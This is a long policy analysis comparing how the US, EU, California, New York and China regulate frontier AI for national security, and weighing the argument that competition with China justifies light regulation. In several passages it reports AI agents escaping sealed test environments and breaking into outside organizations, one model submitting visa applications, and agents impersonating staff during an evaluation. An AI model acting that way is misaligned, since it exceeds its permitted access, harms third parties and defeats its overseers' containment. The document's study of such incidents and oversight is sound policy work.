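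In its first action, taken before its first official meeting, the group told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). It was responding to an Anthropic test model that, according to a State Department spokesman, had submitted visa applications. The group's leaders warned that delays in reporting "will not be tolerated" but announced no penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build the system for reporting hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Michael also led the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so the company may hesitate to tell him more than it must.

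The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on biosecurity and other dual-use risks, on "model control and accountability", and on threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure. The biosecurity part would cover dangers that the June order's benchmark does not measure. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

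On December 3 the White House announced deadlines for carrying out the accord, which had set none. By December 31, 2026, each signer is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Those controls are supposed to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. By then the companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

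These steps address the summer's incidents more directly than the 30-day review does, because an internal team can watch a model throughout its development. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet begun reviewing.

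### Which parts can anyone enforce?

The system mixes methods from security policy and ordinary regulation, and its legal force varies from part to part.

| Part of the system | Kind of policy | What makes people comply |
|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmark and the NSA director's label | Security | The director can apply the label, but it imposes no legal duty on the developer |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Security | Nothing in the order; possible pressure from contracts and other powers |
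| CAISI's testing agreements | Closer to ordinary regulation, through a civilian standards agency | Voluntary agreements |
| Cyber-defense directives in the June order | Security | Binding on civilian federal agencies |
| Prosecution of people who use AI for hacking | Ordinary criminal law | Criminal courts |
| Auditors, internal standards and board committees | Methods of ordinary corporate regulation, without a law behind them | Reputation and pressure from the White House |
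| Incident reports to the task force | Security | A warning with no stated penalty |

The parts of the June order with clear legal force apply to federal agencies and to criminals who use AI. The order places no new legal duty on developers, even though the dangers that prompted it came from their models. Developers that sign the accord commit to more, but it has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The FTC could perhaps act under existing consumer protection law if a signer falsely told customers that it had completed an audit, but it could not use the accord to punish a signer that openly missed the deadline.

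## How does ordinary law handle AI risks to national security?

The White House accord relies on promises, but other governments have imposed legal duties on AI developers. The European Union, California and New York require the makers of the most capable models to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. China requires companies to file their models with the state before offering them to the public. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organizations, and European officials now have to decide whether a law about products covers unreleased models.

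### What Europe requires of developers

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI according to its use, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. It covers much the same risks that concern security agencies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offense and loss of control, along with manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

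The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an online copy of the central provision, lists the extra duties. Developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model and the computers that hold it from intruders. This last duty matters to national security because a foreign agency that stole a model's weights could strip out its safeguards.

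The Act does not prescribe particular tests or security measures. Developers can follow a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed, or show the Commission that they comply by other means. The code is more specific, giving developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

A developer does not need EU approval before releasing a model. If tests suggested that a new model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to reduce the risk before selling the model in Europe, but it would judge for itself whether it had done enough. The European Commission could then act if it disagreed.

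### What the Commission can do

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or through outside experts, and finally require changes or withdrawal from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent, above €9 billion.

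*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a procedural law from July 2026, lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and as much access as the company gives its own employees. The European Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the tests confidential, as classification does in the United States.

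The regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the June export-control letter to Anthropic. Using it requires a formal decision tied to a breach of a published law, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The company can see the documents behind the findings, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts.

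The AI Office has less capacity than these powers suggest. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Until August, it could test a frontier model only if the developer agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the Commission welcoming OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. The Commission can now test models without the developer's consent, but it still needs staff who can find hidden faults in models that even their developers don't fully understand.

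### What the national security exemption leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence service falls outside the Act, as does the service itself. The article also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

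The official reasons, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, are that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law already governs military activity. Defense ministries also have a practical argument that a civilian regulator in Brussels would struggle to assess a weapon without access to secrets that governments do not share even with one another.

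The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. If a developer sells a model to both the public and an army, the army's own targeting system is exempt, but the developer keeps its duties for the public model. The exemption also refers only to AI systems, meaning complete products, while the Act's research exemptions refer to both systems and models. A developer therefore can't easily avoid the rules on general-purpose models by selling to a military.

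The gap is widest for surveillance. The Act's rules apply when a police force uses facial recognition software to find thieves, but not when an intelligence service uses the same software only for national security. In the second case, the Act doesn't require a risk assessment or human oversight. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that the line between national security and public security, which includes ordinary policing, is hard to draw in practice. A government that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to describe its purpose as national security.

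The same article argues that the exemption conflicts with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2020 the court held that EU privacy law applies when a government orders telephone companies to keep or hand over customers' data, even for national security. By that reasoning, a private company that handles data for a spy agency could still be subject to some EU law. Data protection rules and national courts may therefore fill part of the gap. They can protect a person's data, but they do not require anyone to test whether the AI works. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, adds that governments develop much of their security AI out of public view, so people may never learn they have grounds for a complaint.

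### Models that left their test environments

The incidents of summer 2026 involved commercial developers, so the national security exemption was not the obstacle to applying ordinary law. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had broken out of a sealed test environment and found previously unknown software flaws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more powerful, unreleased model. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations.

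OpenAI's own report in August made its position harder to defend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Continuing after earlier escapes looks more like a failure to meet Article 55's requirement to assess and reduce risks than like bad luck with an unknown flaw.

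EU officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that in August the Commission sent its first demands for information under the new powers to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. A spokesman quoted in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) said the demands mostly concerned safety and copyright.

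Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission's questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Commission asked whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. According to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, the Commission also asked how developers would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what developers did with outside testers' safety recommendations.

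Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic had become more specific. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. The European Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether any of the victims were in the EU. It had also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

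The Commission could next open a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings might open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. This process is slower than the June letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI know which law the Commission is applying and can argue about what it means.

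### Is a model under test beyond the law?

The companies' best legal defense is that the Act regulates models on the market, and these models were still in development. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they go on the market. On this reading, OpenAI's unreleased model was not yet a general-purpose model under the Act, so Article 55 did not apply to it. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap in a law designed for finished products.

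There is a good policy reason for such an exclusion. Researchers have to work with unfinished models, and regulators want developers to test models for hacking skills. If each failed test could lead to a fine, companies might test less or withhold the results.

The Commission has several possible answers. Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale, and the code of practice applies throughout a model's life. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies can reply that these duties cover development only for models that they later sell. The case against OpenAI is easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, than for the more powerful model. Even for Sol, much may depend on whether the relevant failures came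 before or after the release.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions" from the Act. The escaped agents acted on real systems, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, such as trying out a medical system in a hospital, and OpenAI had intended to keep its test sealed. The wording could therefore lead to the strange result that the law covers careful field trials but not accidental ones.

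*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written before the incidents, analyzes how the Act treats models that companies use only internally. Pistillo, who works at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, narrowly interprets another exemption, Article 2(6), which covers models made solely for scientific research. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than product development. Under this distinction, training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would count as science, while improving a model that the company plans to sell, or using one to build its successor, would count as product development. A test that reached the open internet would also be hard to classify as controlled.

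Pistillo argues that product research comes under the Act once a company puts a system into service, including for its own use. A model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. An agent with tools and internet access could qualify. The argument is weakest on geography, because the definition requires "own use in the Union" and both companies do most of their work in the United States. Pistillo suggests the Act could also apply to systems whose output people use in the EU, which may be one reason the Commission asked where the victims were.

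On the text alone, the companies have the stronger argument for a model that they never sold or put into service. The Commission's position is stronger for released models and for internal agents doing the company's regular work. A ruling for the companies would leave a model outside the AI Act when its safeguards are weakest, but Article 2(8) still requires research to comply with the rest of EU law. Huxiu notes that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed several crimes. However, criminal hacking laws usually require intent, which is hard to prove when a company was trying to contain its model.

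### When does an incident become reportable?

The duty to report incidents has a similar problem. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a website that hosts AI models doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. It might if the models took personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

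Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that future incidents may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a blog post from a training company, doubts that it did. OpenAI filed a report anyway. It did not file one for the "RubyGems" incident, which was discovered later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to be reportable.

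The same company reported one incident but not another, and the Commission has not publicly settled which choice was right. Regulators would most like to hear about near misses, in which an agent escapes but does little damage, because the next agent may do more. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near-miss reports. The Commission could issue guidance asking for them, but a company could ignore it and argue that the Act defines serious incidents by harm.

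### California and New York

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so the closest equivalent to Europe's rules comes from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

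Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model after negotiated changes. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

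California's fines are small for the companies concerned. One violation could cost Alphabet at most $1 million there, compared with several billion euros in Europe. Publicity may deter a large developer more than the fines do, since customers and investors can compare its published plan with what it does.

California's law is clearer than Europe's about models that a company uses only internally. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and regularly send summaries to the state. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law goes further by also regulating development. But SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behavior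 and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

Requiring companies to write their own rules also causes problems. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's safety plan appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the plan required them only for models that combined strong hacking skills with long-range autonomy, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Violations of a vague plan are harder to prove, so the law may discourage companies from making precise promises.

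### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money. His order can't cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but states may hesitate to pass AI laws if they expect to be sued.

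Supporters of federal preemption (replacing state law with federal law) have a reasonable argument on security. A model released in California is available in every state, and a state emergency office has no intelligence service to tell it what foreign attackers are planning. A single national standard would also spare developers from reporting the same incident under different definitions. SB 53 allows for this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

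The federal government has offered no binding replacement for the state laws. In September 2026 opponents blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory, leaving the voluntary previews under the June order as the main federal check before release. If Congress removed the state laws without passing its own, developers would have no legal duties in the United States that deal specifically with catastrophic risk.

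### China's filing system

In China, ordinary AI regulation and state security overlap. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party. It issued the rules with six other agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

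The company first tests its service and sends the results to the provincial branch, which reviews them before the national office does. Under a standard published in 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. It must refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it should answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything. Officials also put questions to the models, including political ones.

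The Chinese standard covers discrimination, privacy and trade secrets, which Western regulators would recognize, but also calls to overthrow the state and damage to the country's image. A chatbot can therefore fail the same review for leaking a customer's address or for criticizing the leadership. This breadth fits Chinese policy language, which uses a single word for safety and security, but it makes the number of approved models a poor measure of how well China controls catastrophic risks. A separate national framework from 2025 discusses loss of control and biological weapons, but it is not binding.

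China nevertheless has a compulsory check before public launch with a published test standard, which the EU and the United States lack. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, officials acted against more than 3,500 AI products, some of which had skipped the filing. A company that thinks the regulator got it wrong has little recourse, since Chinese courts answer to the Party. The 2023 rules exempt research and services that companies don't offer to the Chinese public, so a Chinese agent that escaped from an internal test would fall outside the filing system, much as OpenAI's may fall outside Article 55. China's cybersecurity laws could still apply to the break-in.

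### How the systems compare

| | European Union | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for an investigation; faster interim measures if urgent | Incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Review before public launch |
| Technical access | Up to the level of the company's own staff, including weights | Mainly company documents | Filing documents and tests of the service |
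| Secrecy | Public rules and powers; confidential company information | Public safety plans; confidential incident reports in California | Public test standard and list of approved services; little explanation of refusals |
| Enforcement | Information requests, but no formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic by December 6, 2026 | A public complaint against OpenAI in California; New York's law not yet in force | Mass action against unfiled products and banned content |

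None of these systems is as fast as a security order once a dangerous model is public, although the EU's interim measures might come close. The EU has the strongest legal right of access, but it has yet to show that it can use that right against a frontier developer. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Under that act, the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms began to take the law more seriously.

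Civilian regulators need help from security agencies for some of this work. The AI Office can ask a developer how it protects its weights, but an intelligence service is more likely to know if foreign spies have already copied them. The office cannot order national intelligence services to share information, because member states remain responsible for national security. It gets technical support from ENISA, the EU's civilian cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Regulators also need help testing models for biological weapons risks, because some of the information an evaluator would need is classified. California's emergency office depends even more on federal agencies. In China, the police helped write the rules.

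Investigating the summer's escapes required much less secret knowledge. The best evidence was in the companies' logs, which showed when agents left their test environments and what staff did next. A civilian regulator with a clear right to those logs could have asked about the May warnings that same month. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers then, and it still has to establish that those powers cover models that are still being tested.

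## Does competition with rival states require lighter regulation?

Many American officials see light regulation as a security policy. They think that legal duties like Europe's would slow American companies in a race with China and so endanger the United States. Whether they are right depends on how long a lead in AI lasts, how much safety rules delay companies, and whether leading makes a country safer.

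### The case for restraint

A lead in AI helps a country defend itself. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies get better tools than their rivals have, and its engineers can find flaws in software before foreign attackers do. Other countries may also build on its technology instead of a rival's. On its *AI Action Plan* website, the White House predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". President Trump called technological dominance "a national security imperative" in the plan's preamble, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*.

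Supporters of restraint also argue that American rules slow American companies but not their foreign rivals. In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He objected that fifty states could impose fifty different sets of rules, which would be hardest on start-ups. A company with ten employees can't easily follow every state legislature. Even the June 2026 order that set up government previews, published in the Federal Register, attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to regulate heavily.

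The last part of the argument is that a country can add rules later if it regulates too little, but may never regain a lost lead. The leader attracts customers and researchers, and its revenue pays for the next data centers. If AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors, a lead of a few months could grow. Anyone who expects AI to surpass people at most intellectual work has a strong reason to worry about this, since the first state with such systems might be able to dictate terms to the others.

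### Why Trump dropped the May draft

This reasoning helped stop the May 2026 draft order on voluntary government testing of new models. Trump told reporters he didn't want to do anything to endanger the lead over China. Mitchell (2026), in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, quotes him as adding, "I really thought that could have been a blocker."

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, gave more specific reasons. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), he feared that voluntary vetting would work as a license and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. That worry gained some support ten days after Trump signed the milder June order, when the Commerce Department used a different power to force two of Anthropic's models offline.

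Other objections had little to do with China. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and called the order "something doomers wanted". Someone in the industry asked why the Treasury would lead the work on software flaws when other agencies had more experience, and wondered whether the government preview would stop companies from giving the model to allied countries for their own safety tests, which would have weakened security.

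The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI favored the voluntary tests, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump shortly before he called off the signing. Musk denied pressing him to shelve the order, PYMNTS reported. Republican voters seem less worried about regulation than Sacks is. In a poll Kahn cites, 79% of them wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which released the poll, campaigns on the dangers of AI, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

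### The "regulation sacrifice"

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an August 2025 paper, gives the name "regulation sacrifice" to the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. The belief makes sense only if three things are true:

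- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase.
- Safety rules cause delays large enough to matter in the race.
- Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty, lightly governed development takes away.

Abiri argues that all three are false, and also finds a narrower version of the same belief in China. In 2023 regulators there dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept the security assessments and content controls.

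### How long does a lead last?

Abiri's evidence on this point comes mainly from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models.

| Test | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
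| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

These figures exaggerate how far China had caught up. MMLU and MATH were becoming easy for the best models, so models with similar scores could still differ greatly in ability. Later figures show a modest American lead. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's best model had an Arena rating of 1,503, against 1,449 for Alibaba's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's. If the ratings work as they do in chess, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. But ordinary users' votes are a poor measure of skills such as breaking into a hardened network, where the gap may be wider.

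Other evidence suggests that a lead in models lasts for months rather than many years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Rivals can also copy a leading model through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Axios reported in August 2026 that senior American officials were complaining more loudly about Chinese companies doing this. However, Stanford HAI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models widened again in 2025 after briefly closing.

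The American lead in computing power looks more durable. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This compares only two sites, but Abiri cites an estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri takes this as evidence that resources don't secure a lasting lead in models. It may also mean that the United States can keep moving ahead even though rivals soon match each model it builds. Money, chips and export controls on chips seem to explain this advantage better than the absence of safety rules does.

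### American companies that choose Chinese models

A better model doesn't guarantee a larger share of the market. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the growing use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

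The report supports the case for lighter regulation in one respect. If the largest ecosystem sets the standards, the United States could lose influence even while its best models stay ahead. Costly new requirements for American open models would make that more likely. But American companies turned to Chinese models when the federal government had no binding safety rules for frontier models, so such rules can't explain their choice.

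The proposed remedies are also forms of regulation. The House chairs want a ban, and Axios reported that the administration has considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. People who oppose safety duties for American developers can support such rules without contradiction, because the rules favor American products. But by supporting them, they accept that companies left alone may choose a model that is bad for national security.

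### What falling prices show

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 with today's best model would cost about $7.70 to do equally well after one year and about $0.60 after two. The rate varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found annual declines of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

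These figures measure the cost of using a model, not of training one. A rival without a good enough model benefits from lower prices only if it can get access to someone else's, so the price decline is only partly relevant to how long a lead lasts. The decline does show that a capability only rich users can afford today may soon be affordable for many others, including criminals. It also makes distillation cheaper, because a rival has to buy or collect many of the model's answers.

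The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability is falling too, though the rate is less certain. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 in 2022, a drop of roughly threefold a year. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, on the forum LessWrong, accepted that the cost of reaching a benchmark score fell 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated how fast training methods improve.

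Staying at the frontier is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Matching this year's best model costs a rival far more than matching last year's, which is fairly cheap.

### How much time do rules cost?

Trump's orders give no figure for how long safety rules delay a new model, and the only delays Abiri reports for AI come from China. The clearest American example is the government's request in June 2026 that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which delayed the public release by about two weeks. OpenAI could keep working on its next model meanwhile. A company loses sales and user feedback while it waits to release a model, but the wait doesn't set back the country's technical ability by the same amount. The August framework also limits how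 a company's own staff use a new model, which could slow research more if engineers rely on that model to build the next one.

Abiri draws most of the evidence on delay from other industries. In Britain, companies that tested financial products in a "sandbox", a trial under the regulator's supervision, got authorization 40% faster than usual. Those that completed the trial attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, although strong companies were probably more likely to complete it. Environmental rules have often led companies to innovate. Abiri also cites an investor survey as early evidence about AI. The investors asked for regulatory clarity, but the survey was about digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies.

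The example of medicines is a bigger problem for Abiri's argument than the paper acknowledges. The median time that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress passed a series of reforms, beginning with a 1992 law on user fees. This shows that a well-run regulator can work much faster, but ten months could still be most of the American lead in AI. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, suggested in May 2026 that the government review AI models somewhat as the FDA reviews drugs. Supporters of restraint have good reason to oppose such reviews if they would take nearly as long as drug reviews.

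Abiri concedes that bad rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks suffered most because they had to spread the fixed cost of compliance over fewer customers. California's AI law reduces this problem by reserving its strictest requirements for the largest developers.

The claim that rules slow only one side is weaker. In a January 2025 post that Abiri quotes, Sacks complained that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". China already had compulsory security assessments for public chatbots, which reportedly delayed the launch of Baidu's Ernie Bot by about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. The Chinese experience suggests that a new rule is hardest on the first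 companies to face it, and that regulators can shorten the delay by deciding early what they want to see.

Opponents of regulation often cite Europe as a warning. Abiri cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets. Bradford accepts that digital regulation also has costs, especially for small firms. Her evidence mostly concerns older privacy and competition laws, so it can't establish what the AI Act will cost.

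### Does moving faster make a country safer?

An American company that develops AI quickly but guards its models poorly may give rivals the benefit of its expensive research. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in late 2025 could misuse Claude itself, so it didn't need an equally good Chinese model. Theft would be worse. Abiri notes that an intruder stole internal details from OpenAI in 2023, and that the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked the same year.

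Hasty testing has also caused harm without any foreign involvement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations. Epoch AI reports that in October, AI agents probed its website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during a safety evaluation by the company Trajectory Labs, but got no private data. None of these incidents was a national catastrophe, but more capable agents could do more damage if testers made the same mistakes.

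Abiri's main example of a present danger is disinformation, where the case for regulation is less convincing. Abiri recommends labels that record where an image came from, along with transparency duties and liability for online platforms. These might help viewers recognize a fake. But a foreign propaganda unit that runs an open model on its own computers will ignore American labeling rules, however strictly the United States regulates its own developers.

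Abiri argues that if rivals match American models within months, racing ahead brings only a brief advantage. But safeguards on American models would then also give only brief protection, because someone else would soon offer the same capabilities without them. Abiri answers that countries need to act together, which is hard for states that are racing each other.

Supporters of restraint can reply that a lead of a few months may matter. The tests at Britain's AI Security Institute showed how much models' hacking skills improved between April and December 2026. A state eight months behind would attack with models as skilled as April's while its opponent had December's. Defenders could use that time to repair their software.

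A lead gives defenders time only if attackers don't have the same model. Anthropic used its lead this way when it offered Mythos Preview to defenders first. Selling a poorly protected model to everyone on the first day would have wasted much of that lead. A short lead is therefore a good argument for developing models fast and getting them to defenders quickly, but a poor one for releasing them to the public without safeguards.

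### Which rules protect the lead?

The race argument is weakest against rules that stop rivals from stealing models. A foreign agency that copied the weights of a frontier model would get the result of billions of dollars of work almost for free. Companies have their own reasons to prevent this, but they may spend too little, because much of the loss would fall on the rest of the country. Tighter security slows research because fewer researchers can access the model, but a country is unlikely to keep its lead if rivals can steal its models.

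The Trump administration accepts part of this. Its 2025 plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, tells agencies to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. It also calls for standards that would help military and intelligence data centers withstand attacks by the most capable states. But the plan does not require commercial developers to protect their models, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to protect the most capable ones.

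Requiring developers to contain models during tests and report escapes also serves security, and it need not delay a launch much. Tests before release are harder to judge. A two-week check for hacking skills can give defenders useful warning, while a review with no deadline could use up the lead over rival states that it is meant to protect.

Many other AI rules have nothing to do with rival states. Trump's December order singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination and says it may force models to give false answers. Such a law may be worth having because it protects people from unfair decisions about jobs or loans, but it doesn't prevent espionage. Legislators have to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, including a small delay to American companies. The administration makes such trade-offs too. The same order tells officials not to propose overriding state laws that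 protect children, even though those laws also differ from state to state.

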